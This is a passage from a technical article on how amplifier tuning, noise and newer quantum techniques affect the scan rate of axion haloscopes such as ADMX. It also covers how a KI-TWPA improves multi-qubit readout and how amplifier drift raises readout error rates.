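where P is the signal power, b the bandwidth of the measurement and k·T_sys·b the noise power at a system noise temperature T_sys. To reach a given SNR, the experiment therefore needs a time proportional to (T_sys/P)². Each position of the rod covers a frequency range proportional to 1/Q. Dividing the range by the time gives

scan rate ∝ B⁴ · V² · C² · Q / T_sys².

For the 2018 run, *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* gives the rate as 157 MHz per year at a system noise of 0.2 K. The formula leaves out the time for rebiasing and other measurements, so the actual rate is this figure multiplied by the share of time spent recording.

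Good tuning is valuable because the scan rate is inversely proportional to the square of T_sys. Reducing the system noise by 20% raises the scan rate by a factor of 1/0.8² = 1.56, the same gain as the 90% cut in tuning time in Boutan's case. There may be room for such a reduction. Carosi and colleagues report an average system noise of 0.59 K, while the cavity was at 0.14 K and half a photon at 1.2 GHz is equivalent to only 0.03 K. But a tuner can't remove all of the excess, because some of it comes from losses in the circulators and cables.

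Faster tuning could also lower the noise by letting the experiment retune more often. In the 2018 run, the SNRI typically varied by no more than 1 dB between measurements about ten minutes apart. If, in the worst case, it fell steadily by the full 1 dB each time, T_sys would rise by 26% before the next rebiasing, and the average scan rate would be 20% below its value just after tuning. A 6-second rebiasing after every 100-second recording would recover most of that loss but take 6% more time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because Guzzetti and colleagues found that the noise a JPA adds stayed very stable over months and was the same at two different gains.

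The formula also shows how much extra noise ADMX could tolerate if its amplifier never needed retuning. If JPA tasks take 40% of the loop, system noise could be 29% higher with a KI-TWPA without slowing the search. If they take 7%, it could be only 4% higher.

### Other ways to scan faster

Haloscopes need much larger speed-ups than these. Jiang, Ruddy and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Accelerated Weak Signal Search Using Mode Entanglement and State Swapping* that existing quantum-limited haloscopes would take thousands of years to search from 1 to 10 GHz for the more weakly coupled of the two standard kinds of axion. A speed-up of 1.56 would shorten a thousand-year search to about 640 years.

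Their own experiment avoids the quantum limit. It uses a superconducting circuit with two resonances, one at 7.454 GHz that stands in for the haloscope's cavity and one at 4.989 GHz for readout. A microwave drive at the difference of the two frequencies swaps the resonances' states, and a second drive at the sum entangles them and provides gain. When the two effects are equally strong, one component of the cavity's field reaches the readout resonance amplified, without added noise. The signal is therefore already stronger before the measurement line adds vacuum noise, and the detector stays sensitive over a wider band.

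Jiang and colleagues tested this with a synthetic axion signal about 1% as strong as the vacuum fluctuations. They moved the signal past the cavity in 10 kHz steps and repeated the search 210 times. The signal-to-noise ratio was 2.36 times that of the same circuit operating as a quantum-limited haloscope. Scan rate is proportional to the square of this ratio, so the search was 5.6 times as fast.

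The result comes from a measurement with no magnet and a fixed-frequency cavity, not from a working haloscope. The method may also help less at ADMX's frequencies, where thermal noise exceeds vacuum noise. At 1.2 GHz, a cavity at 0.14 K emits about two photons of thermal noise, four times the half photon of vacuum noise. Squeezing, an earlier technique that reduces vacuum noise in one component of the wave while increasing it in the other, has doubled the scan rate of a real axion search.

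| Change | Scan rate multiplied by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JPA tasks cut by 90%, from 7% of the loop | 1.07 | Projected from published timings |
| JPA tasks cut by 90%, from 40% of the loop | 1.56 | Projected from Boutan's figure |
| System noise reduced by 20% | 1.56 | Projected from the formula |
| Quality factor doubled | 2 | Projected from the formula |
| Magnetic field raised from 7.6 to 9.4 T | 2.3 | Projected from the formula |
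| Squeezing | 2 | Measured in an axion search |
| Entanglement and state swapping | 5.6 | Measured with a synthetic signal |
| The same method in a real search | About 20 | Projected by Jiang and colleagues |

Faster tuning becomes more valuable if one of the other methods works. Suppose the JPA takes 7 of 100 units of time and a new technique makes the recording 5.6 times faster. The recording shrinks from 93 units to 16.6, but the JPA still takes 7, so the search speeds up only 4.2 times. Cutting the time for JPA tasks by 90% as well raises the speedup to 5.8 times. Faster tuning would then make the search 1.36 times faster, compared with 1.07 times today. The new technique also needs tuning, because the two drives have to stay balanced and the circuit becomes unstable if they are too strong.

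### Eighteen cavities, eighteen amplifiers

The many-cavity haloscopes planned for higher frequencies would multiply the tuning work. Dyson and colleagues describe a design with 18 cavities for 2 to 4 GHz, although nobody has committed to building a large experiment in that range. The array would scan 18² = 324 times as fast as one cavity if the cavities' signals add in phase, but only 18 times as fast if their phases are unrelated.

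A single amplifier for all 18 cavities would keep tuning simple, but the signals would have to be combined in hardware before they reached it, so software could no longer correct their phases. If two cavities stopped working, the scan rate would also fall further, to 62% of normal, compared with 79% if each cavity had its own amplifier. The design therefore uses 18 JPAs, with 54 settings in total.

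The software rebiases all the JPAs at once, so tuning 18 doesn't take 18 times as long as tuning one. But it has to wait for the slowest one, and failures become more likely. If each JPA tuned successfully 99% of the time, at least one of the 18 would fail in about one attempt out of six. Each rebiasing also changes the phase of the amplified signal, so the software has to send a common test tone through all the chains and correct for the differences. A typical phase error of 15 degrees would reduce the scan rate by 12%.

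Dyson and colleagues expect rebiasing to take 32 days of a 36-month search, or 16 with a better algorithm. Eliminating it would increase recording time by 6 or 7%. Other delays are longer. The first cooldown and an exchange of tuning rods could take nine months, and moving the rods back to check candidate signals could take another 166 days.

The 32 days don't match the article's description, however. With a rebiasing every 6.67 kHz, as the article assumes, covering the range would take 300,000 rebiasings, or 260 days at 75 seconds each. A total of 32 days corresponds to a step of about 54 kHz, which is more plausible because a resonant amplifier's bandwidth tends to grow with its frequency. The 6.67 kHz figure is probably a mistake. If it is correct, rebiasing would take up almost a quarter of the search, and a faster method would be essential.

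### What a KI-TWPA does for qubit readout

In *Measurable Improvement in Multi-Qubit Readout*, Castellanos-Beltran, Howe and colleagues (2025) measured how much a KI-TWPA improves the readout of an eight-qubit chip. All eight qubits share one line, and their readout resonators lie between 5.7 and 7.2 GHz.

The researchers cooled the chip twice, once with a HEMT as the first amplifier and once with the KI-TWPA in front of it, and removed all the extra components for the HEMT run. Switching the pump on and off would have been the simplest test, but it would have overstated the amplifier's benefit by leaving out the signal lost in its line and in the components around it.

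The researchers used the qubits to calibrate the power. Each photon in a readout resonator lowers the qubit's frequency by a known amount, so they could work out from the shift how much power reached the chip. From that, they calculated the gain and noise of the whole chain.

For one qubit, the share of correct measurements rose from 96.2% to 97.8%, so errors fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The signal-to-noise ratio after 1 microsecond improved by a factor of 1.45, the largest improvement reported. Since this ratio grows with the square root of the measurement time, the KI-TWPA could in principle match the HEMT's result in about half the time.

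The improvement could have been larger, because the amplifier's gain was more than 10 dB below the median of other chips from the same wafer and the qubits were not designed for fast readout. Two of the eight resonators also lay below the amplifier's band, where it attenuated the signal and made the noise worse. The study shows the benefit of using a KI-TWPA, but it doesn't measure the value of automatic or faster tuning.

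### How drift causes readout errors

Repeated measurements of a qubit form two bell curves, one for each state. The electronics classify each result as 0 or 1 by comparing it with a threshold halfway between the curves. Castellanos-Beltran and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the distance between the curves' centres divided by √(σ₀² + σ₁²), where σ₀ and σ₁ are the widths of the curves. With equal widths and a ratio of 3, the overlap causes errors in 1.7% of measurements. If the amplifier drifts and the system noise temperature doubles, the ratio falls to 2.1 and the error rate rises to 6.7%, which only better amplifier settings can reverse.

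Drift in the amplifier's phase can instead move both curves in the same direction while the threshold stays fixed. In the same example, a shift of half a curve's width raises the average error rate to 2.9%, with 5.3% for one state and 0.4% for the other. The electronics can correct this by moving the threshold, without retuning the amplifier. Retuning can also cause such a shift, as it does in ADMX's JPAs, so an agent that changed the settings during a computation could create errors. It would be safer to retune between computations and then reset the thresholds.

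### One amplifier for many qubits

A shared readout amplifier has to add little noise at every qubit's frequency at once, and a high average SNRI doesn't guarantee that every qubit benefits. Suppose one setting gives an SNRI of 10 dB for seven qubits and 0 dB for the eighth, while another gives 8 dB for all eight. The first has the higher average (8.75 dB), but the eighth qubit gets no benefit from the amplifier. A better target is the SNRI of the worst qubit, or the measured error rate of each qubit.

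Gain matters only at the readout frequencies. In the eight-qubit experiment, the gain rippled about every 25 MHz, and each readout resonator's linewidth was much narrower than that. A tuner could therefore measure only a narrow window around each of the eight readout frequencies and look for settings that keep the gain dips away from them.

The best tuning target also depends on which amplifier comes next. In their 2026 study, Howe and colleagues connected two KI-TWPAs in series. When a HEMT followed them, they tuned for the highest gain-bandwidth product, because the HEMT supplied the rest of the gain. Without the HEMT, they needed about 40 dB from the two KI-TWPAs to overcome the noise of a room-temperature amplifier, so they tuned for maximum gain. This chain added less than 2 quanta of noise over a 1 GHz band. An agent trained for one arrangement would choose poor settings in the other.

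Tuning speed matters less than the choice of target. If an amplifier needs ten minutes of tuning a day, even instant tuning would free up only 0.7% of the computer's time. The case for automation is stronger in a large machine. For instance, a machine with 10,000 qubits and one amplifier for every ten qubits would have 1,000 amplifiers. Tuning them by hand, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours after every cooldown. An automatic tuner could work on many at once.
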